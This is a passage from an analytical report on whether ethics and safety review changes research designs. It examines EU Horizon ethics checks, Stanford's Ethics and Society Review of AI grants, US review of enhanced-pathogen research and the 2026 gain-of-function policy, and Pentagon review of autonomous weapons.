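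De Waele and colleagues suggest that so few projects needed checks because the early review and good communication from project officers had already dealt with the problems. That may be right, but the figures would be the same if experts didn't ask for many checks, and there is no way to tell without the results of the checks.

### The EU cuts back its conditions

When Horizon Europe replaced Horizon 2020 in 2021, the EU reformed its ethics review to concentrate on serious or complex issues. The reform greatly reduced the share of projects that received conditions. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) covers 14,969 projects that had gone through ethics review by early January 2025. Reviewers had cleared 90.6% of them without conditions, compared with 44% under Horizon 2020, and had attached conditions to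 9.4%, down from 55%.

The Commission can't prove that the reform caused the drop, but thinks it did because it found no other change in the programme that would explain it. It seems unlikely that applicants became good enough at handling ethics issues in advance to account for a fall this big, since Buljan's team saw no sign of improvement between 2016 and 2019.

The Commission justified the reform by saying that the great majority of projects raise neither serious nor complex ethics questions, and it counts the change as a simplification for 46% of proposals. It evidently believes the EU has lost little, in which case most of the old conditions were probably paperwork. But if those conditions often improved designs, the EU has given up those improvements in nearly half of the projects it funds.

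Nobody has checked whether the European Union's ethics appraisals change what funded teams build. The European Commission concedes that it can't assess the quality of the appraisals because they are not monitored. It says it has not heard of any increase in relevant incidents, but this is weak reassurance because a change in how a technology works would rarely show up as an incident during the grant. A researcher with access to the files could take similar projects from before and after 2021 and compare what the teams planned with what they built.

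### How Stanford's review works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 as a condition of grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Unlike the EU's checklist, it includes direct questions about design.

With each proposal, researchers submit a statement of about a page on the risks their work could pose to society. The Stanford Ethics and Society Review's instructions, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, recommend addressing each risk in three steps. Researchers first describe what could go wrong once the work has left the lab and is out of their control. They then give a principle that people in their field should follow to reduce the risk, and finally commit to a way of applying it in their own research design.

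One example in the instructions concerns software that senses things about people, which employers or authoritarian governments might use for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment is to run the software on the user's own device and keep all the data there. A team that adopted this commitment would be changing the system's design.

The organisers added the requirement to address mitigation after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. In the first year, 14 of 35 statements on smaller grants discussed matters that an IRB is responsible for, such as the safety of people in a lab study. The current instructions exclude such matters.

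At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal and its statement, one from roughly the same field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their level of concern from 1 to 5. Applicants see the comments, without the reviewers' names, but not the scores. The chairs use the scores to decide which proposals the panel should discuss.

Some proposals then pass with comments. For the others, the researchers must reply in writing, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied. If the two sides can't agree, HAI's leadership decides, so the panel can delay funding and recommend against a project but can't veto it.

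Of the 41 proposals in the first year, 6 were for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel asked for a reply on all 6 large proposals and on 10 of the seed proposals (29%), 3 of which went through more than one round.

The panelists were better at finding problems than at solving them. On 26 of the 35 seed proposals, at least one panelist raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. The panelists suggested specific ways to reduce a risk on 6 proposals and a possible collaborator on 2. Some researchers complained about this to Bernstein and colleagues, including one in medicine who said that the hard part was working out how important a concern was, and that the panel hadn't helped with it.

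The review has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI's (2024) response to a US National Science Foundation consultation on research ethics. The most common risk was bias, which came up in 80% of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse (61%) and making existing inequities worse (60%).

That figure for misuse is far above the EU's. Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals received 195 flags for misuse, so fewer than 2% of the proposals screened were flagged for it. Some of the gap must come from the subject, since Stanford's review covers only AI while the EU schemes fund everything from history to chemistry. Reviewers also tend to find what they are asked to look for, and Stanford's applicants have to describe what could happen after the research leaves the lab.

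### A chemical-toxicity predictor and other cases

The clearest published example of a changed plan at Stanford involves an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. Chemists could use it to avoid dangerous compounds, but someone else could use it to pick the most poisonous ones.

According to Stanford HAI, the researchers noticed this while writing their statement, helped by the example risks in the instructions. They committed to telling users what the tool was for and to setting up monitoring of its use. The panelists thought the tool would be so attractive to malicious users that the team should do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, people in industry and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily went back to the panel for more help, which led the review's organisers to develop a framework for dealing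 with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The review changed the team's plans for releasing and monitoring the tool. If the researchers built the monitoring into the tool, that was also a fairly modest design change. Nothing in the account suggests that they dropped the algorithm or made it predict less. Doing so would have been difficult, because honest chemists need the tool to recognise poisons. The framework may matter more in the long run if other teams adopt it. The account comes from people who run the review, and it describes what the team promised, not what it later did.

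Bernstein and colleagues describe other cases, with widely varying results. The AI-tutor team accepted a real constraint on its design, but the panel required less of a team working on sensors to detect stress at work. It asked which features of the design would stop oppressive employers or governments from abusing the sensors, and the researchers replied mostly about how they would protect their data. The panel eventually settled for a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in all their papers on the project.

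In a third case, researchers wanted to build models to analyse remote-sensing images for sustainability work. They warned that authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance, but added that such states already had the resources to build their own. The panelists objected that naming a danger does nothing to prevent it. They made some suggestions and approved the project without asking for a reply.

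### Testing Stanford's 58%

Stanford's 58%, the share of surveyed researchers who reported an influence on their design, comes from a small sample. (The EU's 58% is a coincidence and measures something else, the share of proposals that received conditions.)

The percentages are consistent with 15 of 26 respondents saying yes. The published version of the study, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 77%, so the true figure could be well under half or about three quarters.

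That interval accounts only for chance. Nobody from 12 of the 35 seed projects replied, and researchers who got nothing out of the review may have been less inclined to respond. If none of those 12 projects changed, the share would fall to about 38%. But the survey went only to holders of seed grants, and the review probably had more influence on the six large projects, all of which had to answer the panel's questions.

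The word "influenced" is also vague. Among respondents whom the panel had asked for a reply, 67% reported an influence on design, which means that around half of the others did too, although the panel had approved their projects without asking for anything. Writing the statement may have been enough to influence them. One engineer recalled the team spending two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology, so as not to be embarrassed in front of the panel. A design change that came out of such a session would be an effect of the gate. Some respondents may also have reported an influence because the review had made them think.

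The interviews were a harder test, because the interviewers asked for concrete changes. Of 16 researchers from 15 projects, only 4 could name one. Two of the changes were significant, including a possible switch of the whole research question to privacy. Another 6 researchers were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five thought the review had changed nothing, and one said the panel's points about data collection had come too late, because the project had already collected its data.

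If we count only the changes that people could name, and assume that projects without interviews had none, about 11% of the seed projects changed. That figure is surely too low, and the survey's 58% is probably too high, so a sensible guess for *c* at Stanford lies between them. Even 11% would be a respectable result for a process that takes most applicants a page of writing.

All of this evidence is self-reported. Bernstein's team used interviewers from outside the review and the funding programme, but the respondents had just received money through the process, and all of them were willing to go through it again. They also stood to gain more from the review than a better design. In the survey, 73% agreed that it made public criticism of their project less likely, as did everyone whom the panel had asked for a reply. The review could protect a project in this way, and so legitimise it, without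 changing it.

However, one engineer who had been through several rounds of review felt that the panel's questions would never change the design, and that answering them was "a little bit like busy work".

The lack of a comparison group matters because a few participants said the review was why they had applied to the programme. They may have been more thoughtful about ethics than most, and might have made the same changes after talking to a colleague instead.

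The biggest gap is that nobody has published a check on whether the researchers kept their promises. In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for grant holders to report annually on how their projects had changed. Neither their study nor Stanford HAI's 2024 submission gives results from such reports, so *d*, the share of changes later undone, is unknown.

Bernstein and colleagues answer the worry about academic freedom by pointing out that researchers can still pursue a project with other funding. This is a fair answer, but it also means that a determined team could build its original design with another funder's money.

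HAI could run a better test by choosing at random which proposals get the panel's comments straight away and which get them a few months later, then asking outsiders who don't know which proposals are in which group to compare the two sets of plans. It could also follow the same projects over time, as researchers have started to do for AI conferences, where reviewers can flag ethical problems in a finished paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) looks at what happens to flagged papers when their authors resubmit them, and notes that earlier studies of ethics review at these conferences did not consider whether it shapes the research. With grants, the researcher would compare the original proposal, the commitments made to the panel and the system the team finally built.

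## Review of dangerous pathogen research in the United States

An experiment on a dangerous pathogen can harm people outside the study, whom IRBs hardly consider. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) therefore set up a separate review, known as P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), for proposals that might create or use a more dangerous version of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. In seven years the reviewers saw only four projects, and they changed or turned down at least part of each one.

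### Why scientists disagree about these experiments

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. In 2016, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, concluded that only a small part of this research was risky enough to need extra oversight. That part consisted of experiments that could produce a pathogen that spreads widely among people and makes many of them seriously ill.

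The best-known examples are two studies of H5N1 bird flu published in 2012. H5N1 occasionally infects people but doesn't spread easily between them. The researchers altered the virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which have respiratory systems similar to ours. The work showed which mutations might let the virus spread this way in nature, so people monitoring outbreaks could look for them. But a virus with those mutations now existed in a laboratory, and others could read how to make it.

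Two lapses at federal laboratories in 2014 added to the worry about accidents, although neither involved gain-of-function research. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed, and researchers at the FDA found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room.

For GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), auditors asked eight experts about the benefits and risks. Seven said that the disputed experiments had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the seven thought the advances were only incremental. Seven also said that the experiments posed safety or security risks. They split evenly on whether the work had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. One supporter said that researchers had used it to generate the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell cultures and test a vaccine. One sceptic replied, in effect,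 that drug developers respond to threats found in nature, and that a mutation discovered in a laboratory may never appear there. (The even split says little about opinion in the field, because GAO chose half of the experts partly to balance the two sides.)

GAO found no illness or outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had definitely come from this kind of research. One of the eight experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible, as were other explanations. A reviewer therefore has to weigh the risk of a disaster against benefits that may take decades to arrive, with little data on either.

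### The 2014 funding pause

In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), NIH identified 21 projects with such experiments.

The pause changed which experiments some researchers did. Two of the teams had won grants in 2013 for work on bird flu, and under the pause they had to spend the money on other research within the same awards. This was a larger change than almost any in IRB records. But officials paused research by category, without deciding whether any particular experiment was worth its risk.

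The biosecurity board recommended a more selective approach in 2016. It wanted a group of specialists from several fields to review the riskiest proposals before anyone funded them, and it asked the government to find ways to oversee such work whoever paid for it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued guidance in January 2017, and later that year HHS wrote its own framework, which covered only proposals for HHS funding. White House officials told GAO they had understood at the time that federal funds supported most research of this kind.

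### How a proposal went through P3CO

A proposal could reach P3CO only after scientific reviewers had judged it and an agency was considering funding it. The agency's staff then had to ask whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens".

HHS defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence (the severity of the disease it causes). Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous. The framework also excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing wild viruses, and activities needed to develop and produce vaccines.

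Most of these decisions fell to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research on such pathogens. A programme officer picked out proposals that might qualify, and a committee at the institute decided which to refer to the department.

The department's review group, which the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) coordinated, received the proposal with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. It applied eight criteria:

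1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, safer method would answer the same question equally well.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
6. The researchers are likely to communicate the results responsibly.
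7. The type of funding allows continued oversight.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The third criterion covers the wider effects that IRBs have to leave out. The fourth is most directly relevant to design, because reviewers have to ask whether the team could learn the same thing another way.

The group then made a nonbinding recommendation. The funding agency decided whether to pay for the work, wrote any conditions into the award and told the group and OSTP what it had done. HHS officials told GAO that the National Security Council had chosen this arrangement during the drafting of the 2017 guidance, on the principle that only the funding agency could award money or attach conditions to it. NIAID therefore decided both which proposals the reviewers saw and how to act on their advice.

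### The four projects

ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists every project that went through the process.

| Project | Referred | What the funder did |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | 2018 | Funded it, with changes written into the award |
| Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | 2018 | Funded it, with changes written into the award |
| Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | 2019 | Funded it without the enhanced-pathogen part |
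| Not public | 2024 | Funded none of it |

The first two projects were the 2013 bird-flu grants that the pause had interrupted. The review group found no feasible, equally good alternative with less risk, and recommended changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. NIAID required these changes as conditions of the awards. GAO checked the documents and found that the conditions matched the recommendations. The only condition it gives as an example is extra reporting, which would not necessarily change any experiment. Since the reviewers had accepted the method, the central experiments probably went ahead much as planned.

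The delay may have mattered more to these teams than the conditions did. NIAID didn't release the money for the experiments until 2019, more than four years after the pause began, and its support for the second project ended in August 2020.

ASPR and GAO give different accounts of the third project. ASPR reports that the review group found the enhanced-pathogen part unacceptable as proposed and that NIAID recommended removing it. GAO reports that the group found the proposal acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. Both accounts could be true if "unacceptable as proposed" meant that the safeguards were too weak. In that case, the funder was stricter than the reviewers. Either way, the government paid for different experiments from those originally proposed.

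None of the four projects reviewed under P3CO passed unchanged, although critics of ethics review often suspect that reviewers approve nearly everything as proposed. Two projects lost all their enhanced-pathogen work, so *c*, the rate of design changes, was at least 50%. It was 100% if the conditions on the other two, both bird-flu grants, altered the experiments. Even 50% is well above the 9.4% of Horizon Europe projects that received any conditions at all. But four cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers in at least two of them had already lost years to the pause.

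### What the reviewers did not see

Four referrals in seven years may be the right number, because the framework was meant for a small group of experiments that few laboratories can or want to do. It may also be far too low, because the review group could consider only the research that a funding agency chose to refer.

The closest thing to a total comes from an older policy on dual-use research of concern, which is research that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Under rules from 2012 and 2014, researchers had to identify projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible. Their institution assessed the risk and wrote a plan to reduce it. The plan could change the design of the research, and the funding agency had to approve it.

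NIH officials told GAO that from December 2017 to June 2024 the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents. It is tempting to compare the four P3CO cases with this figure and conclude that almost everything escaped review, but the figure is a poor denominator for several reasons:

- It counts work with a listed agent whether or not anyone planned to make the agent more dangerous. A study of how to treat an infection could count as much as an attempt to make it spread faster.
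- It leaves out pathogens that were not on the list. The COVID-19 virus was not on it, although an experiment to make that virus more transmissible could easily qualify for P3CO.
- It counts long projects repeatedly. If 250 projects were running in a typical year and each lasted five years, only about 50 new ones would start each year.
- It covers work that NIH supported, so it misses proposals that researchers withdrew or that NIH turned down.

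To calculate *r*, the share of relevant proposals that reach review, we would need the number of proposals that a careful outsider would have expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. Nobody has published that number, so *r* is unknown for P3CO. HHS regularly reports to the White House on its dual-use projects, including their risks and the steps taken to reduce them. In 2026 GAO recommended publishing more of this information. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, although officials at ASPR and the CDC supported sharing general information about their reviews.

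### "Reasonably anticipated"

The number of referrals depended heavily on the words "reasonably anticipated" in the framework. One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean an experiment was more likely than not to produce an enhanced pathogen, while other people might take it to mean that the result was certain. A project with a 20% chance of producing a pandemic virus would escape review under either reading, though most people would presumably want it reviewed.

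GAO criticised HHS in 2023 for not setting a standard. Officials at HHS and the CDC agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance advising staff to include doubtful cases. That advice should have increased referrals, yet HHS received only three in the framework's first five years, all from NIAID.

GAO also complained that the department kept the review group's membership secret and did not explain how it applied its criteria. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, and that publishing details of proposals could reveal the researchers' intellectual property. Those are decent reasons for withholding names and plans, but the department could have published the members' fields of expertise without endangering anyone. By December 2025, the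 department had carried out neither GAO's recommendation on the standard nor the one on openness.

Predicting the result of an experiment is difficult even with a clear standard, because researchers often do an experiment to find out what will happen. (Reviewers face a similar problem when they try to predict the abilities of an AI model before anyone has trained it.)

Under NIAID's procedures, researchers whose proposal qualified for the department's P3CO review could go through the review, modify or remove the work that required it, or submit a new proposal.

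P3CO review may do the most good when a team drops a dangerous experiment to avoid the delay, because the design changes without anyone having to refuse the work. But a team could also drop a valuable experiment whose risks the reviewers would have accepted, or do the work later with other money. ASPR's list includes none of these cases because they never reached the department. There is no count of them, so P3CO's effect on design could be much larger than the four listed projects indicate.

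ASPR, another part of HHS that funds research, has a policy of rejecting any proposal that involves gain-of-function work, so it doesn't need case-by-case review. FDA officials told GAO that their agency had never refused a pathogen project because of the research risks. This could be because its review is lax or because the FDA tends to support less risky research. GAO examined the agencies' written procedures but not whether staff followed them, so its findings don't show which explanation is correct.

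### The Wuhan coronavirus grant

The most bitter dispute over which projects to review concerns an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a US non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The project studied the risk that SARS-like coronaviruses in bats would spread to people. NIH did not refer it for P3CO review.

NIH gave GAO two reasons. Nobody had shown that these newly found bat viruses could infect people, so the viruses did not meet the definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. NIH also did not expect the planned experiments to make the viruses more virulent or more transmissible in humans.

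The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Studies published in 2013 and 2015, before the framework existed, helped show that some coronaviruses from horseshoe bats can infect human cells. Infecting cells in a dish doesn't prove that a virus can infect a person, let alone cause a pandemic, so NIH's reading of the definition was defensible. But a definition that covers only viruses that are already likely pandemic threats will miss experiments that might turn a less dangerous virus into one.

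NIH did notice a risk once the work had started. The team's second annual report said it had built chimeras, viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses. NIH then added a condition to the next year's award, requiring the researchers to stop work on any SARS-like or MERS-like chimera that grew more than a set amount faster than the original strain. NIH officials chose growth as a warning sign because they had little data on how these new viruses would behave in people.

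This kind of condition was sensible because it relied on a measurement and not only on a forecast. But it depended on the grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, to monitor the laboratories it paid and report what they found. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had not monitored them adequately and ended that part of the grant. An unenforced condition adds to *d*, the share of changes later undone.

The grant has drawn so much attention because some people suspect that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. A House of Representatives subcommittee raised the possibility of an accident involving gain-of-function research in a 2024 report. NIH's failure to refer the grant for review is not evidence for that theory, and a natural origin would not show that NIH was right not to refer it.

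### The suspensions of 2025

OSTP issued a policy in May 2024 that would have combined the rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. Agencies had until May 2025 to adapt. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing OSTP to revise or replace that policy and to have agencies suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH suspended projects in June. It also terminated funding for such work in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight.

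According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. That is nearly twice as many as NIH identified for the 2014 pause, and ten times as many as P3CO ever reviewed.

The choice of projects is odd if the aim was to prevent pandemics. The suspended projects included research on tuberculosis, which kills many people but spreads slowly and is treatable, and antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. They may have been suspended because the order covered far more than pandemic viruses, including work that makes microbes resistant to drugs. A suspension improves a project's design only if the researchers use the time to rewrite it.

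### The policy of July 2026

The replacement policy came out on 20 July 2026. In its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright, where P3CO had allowed it after review. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful;
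2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The first category includes mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some scientists fear they could threaten all living things. The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming. Purely computational work is generally exempt.

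Research that might produce one of these outcomes, but doesn't clearly meet the definition, counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The government can still fund it after an independent body reviews it.

Under the policy, researchers make the first decision. Before applying for federal money, the lead investigator must state in writing whether the project meets either definition, and the institution must certify the answer. If the answer may be yes, the investigator and a committee of at least five experts at the institution initially analyze the project's risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the investigator and committee must then write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.

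The plan must include any changes to the experiments needed to prevent dangerous gain-of-function research, so the new gate affects experimental design unusually directly. The independent body should give the agency a recommendation within 90 days, and the changes then become conditions of the award. The institution's committee must check at least once a year that the team is following those conditions.

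All of this should increase *r*. A careless or dishonest researcher can no longer stay silent and hope that a programme officer won't notice, and funding agencies must also look for cases that researchers missed. The policy also partly fixes the vague wording that GAO complained about. A project now "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". But the policy doesn't define the "substantial risk" that separates banned research from research that may go to review.

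The independent body may audit up to 25% of negative statements each year, choosing them at random. If it audited the full 25%, it would have about a 68% chance of selecting at least one of four false statements, and the auditors would still have to recognise that the statement was false. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could also audit almost none.

An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. A researcher whose work unexpectedly falls within the restrictions must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and failing to recognise and report it can bring the same penalties. Funding recipients must also confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the law on false claims, so a false statement could lead to a fraud case.

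### Has the new review body started work?

Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the independent body. As of early December, ASPR had posted no reviews under the new policy, and it still said on its web page that a federally funded research centre would administer the body, with details to follow. The body may formally exist, but there is no public evidence that it has reviewed anything.

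The delay affects projects already on hold. NIH told researchers in a late July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that suspended projects would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. The White House policy also keeps the suspension in force until the review mechanisms exist. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and train their researchers.

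### Objections from researchers

The American Society for Microbiology objects to the breadth of the ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society believes ending research in several of the categories would make it harder for the country to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research to detect, prevent and treat illness.

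Some people who want stricter oversight are also unhappy with the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, told the journalists that the policy was so uncertain in practice that it could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

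A team might, for example, grow drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to learn which mutations doctors should test for. This would make a pathogen resistant to a useful drug, which is the third outcome on the list. The government's ability to fund the work would depend on whether anyone thought an escape could have serious enough consequences. A cautious university might tell the team not to apply, since a wrong answer could cost the university five years of funding, while an unnecessary declaration would only take time.

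The government replies that some experiments aren't worth their risk anywhere, and that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons. Under the policy, reviewers must also weigh a project's contribution to such countermeasures against the possible harm. These provisions protect a company testing a nearly finished vaccine better than they protect a laboratory doing the basic research that might lead to one, because the benefits of basic research are harder to show in advance. The experts GAO interviewed could not agree on those benefits even for experiments completed years ago.

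If the review body helps teams in borderline cases find safer ways to answer their questions, the policy could change experimental designs more often than P3CO did. But if reviews are slow and the boundary stays unclear, researchers will probably avoid the whole area, including experiments the body would have approved.

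## Ethics and legal review in defence research

Defence research often aims to produce something dangerous, so its reviewers often can't treat danger as a reason to refuse a project, as a reviewer of pathogen research can when a project would make a virus more dangerous. The National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations*, part of a study of new military technology, notes that civilian researchers ordinarily try to avoid harm, while some military researchers can only try to avoid unnecessary harm. Defence reviewers therefore concentrate on whether a weapon is lawful, whether it will behave as its operators expect and whether people can control it.

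The outcome of a defence review depends on how engineers build the weapon, so the review ought to affect design more than an IRB does, but there is very little public evidence that it has. Some weapons need formal approval from officials or lawyers. Other projects get ethics advisers, who can't stop work from going ahead, and some funders screen proposals before funding them.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

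Since 2012, the US military has required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense revised this policy in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has chosen.

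Senior review is in addition to the ordinary review of weapons. According to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026), three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

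For the first review, the weapon's developers have to show that:

- commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force;
- the weapon will stay within a set area and time, and otherwise stop or ask the operator what to do;
- the design makes failures unlikely and limits the damage they cause, including failures that an enemy brings about by tampering;
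- there is a plan for realistic testing;
- lawyers have done a preliminary legal review.

By the second review, the developers have test results, so the officials can check whether the weapon works as planned. The officials must also be satisfied that operators can understand its controls and have trained on them.

Since 2023 a working group has prepared cases for the senior reviewers. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group's job was essentially "to put the paper package together" and that the senior reviewers still made the decision. They can demand an expensive redesign, but they all work for the department that wants the weapon, and nobody from outside it takes part in the review.

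On paper, this is one of the best-timed gates in government. These officials see a weapon before formal development, when they can still ask for a different one, whereas most of the EU's civilian ethics requirements fell due after the researchers had signed a contract. But before formal development begins, a laboratory may already have spent years on prototypes, and the military may have become attached to one of them.

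### Exemptions and the missing cases

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, which include many guided missiles and armed drones;
- weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden attack, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects (the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship, is the usual example);
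- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a radar.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed systems. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

Software creates another gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. A program that only recommends targets to an officer can influence hundreds of strikes without being an autonomous weapon, because it does not fire anything. The officer is supposed to judge the recommendations but may have only seconds to do so.

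In 2019, when the policy was about seven years old, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. This is perhaps less surprising given all these ways to avoid review. The publication suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or the weapons that did had received waivers.

A third possibility is that developers designed their systems to avoid review. A company building a drone that finds and attacks tanks would need approval from senior officials twice if the drone chose its own targets. If an operator had to confirm each target, the drone would be semi-autonomous and need neither approval. The company might well add the confirmation step to avoid a year-long approval process. That would be a real design change, and arguably the one policymakers most wanted, but the number of reviews would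 still be zero.

The change might also be easy to reverse. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because policy requires people to use them that way. Since only a rule requires the human decision, a commander under pressure could ask for a different rule.

Nobody outside the government can say how many weapons have gone through senior review since 2019. The Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which ones it had reviewed or would review (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023), and it was still saying little in June 2026. There is no public case of senior reviewers changing or stopping a weapon. The rate of design changes among reviewed projects, *c*, is therefore unknown, and there was apparently nothing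 to calculate it from in the policy's first seven years.

The review may have made autonomous weapons more likely. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised directive looked like an extra layer of control but was probably meant as "a green light". Under the vaguer 2012 version, a project manager couldn't be sure what reviewers would want. Clear criteria make it safer to propose such a weapon. If Klare is right, that uncertainty had deterred some projects, and improving the procedure weakened the deterrent. This isn't necessarily bad, because a project that meets the criteria should be better controlled than one that never had to meet them.

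### Legal review of new weapons

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, created a much broader gate. Under Article 36, a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This applies to new bullets as well as autonomous drones. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974.

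The lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does with chemical weapons. If none does, they consider whether the weapon would cause suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether soldiers could direct it at military targets and limit its effects. They can then clear it, reject it, or clear it with restrictions, such as a ban on using it near towns. Such a restriction could save many lives, but manufacturers would still build the same weapon.

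Autonomous weapons make legal review harder. Lawyers reviewing a shell can look at how far its fragments fly. Whether an autonomous weapon can distinguish a soldier from a civilian depends on its sensors, its software and where it operates, and could change with a software update. Lawyers can't judge this from a specification, so they depend on the people who test the weapon.

Article 36 doesn't oblige governments to publish their reviews, and few cases are public. In one that is, a 1988 US Army legal memorandum concluded that it was lawful to use lasers as weapons against people. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned against lasers designed to blind. In 1995 the Pentagon renounced such lasers, an international conference adopted a protocol banning them, and the Army cancelled its Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on a rifle.

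The Army's lawyers had not necessarily made a mistake, since their job was to apply existing law. But the case suggests that legal review is unlikely to produce new ethical limits. Campaigners and diplomats created those limits, and lawyers could then enforce them. Contractors who know about the ban will presumably not propose blinding lasers, so the ban now has most of its effect before legal review begins.

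### Ethics advisers at DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious research for the US military, much of it years away from being a weapon. It starts about 50 programmes a year, according to its *Introducing ELSI* (2024). ELSI stands for ethical, legal and societal implications. DARPA's stated aims include making "design decisions to maximize benefits and opportunities and minimize risks and harms". It appointed the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof as its first ELSI visiting scholar to develop a process for making such decisions.

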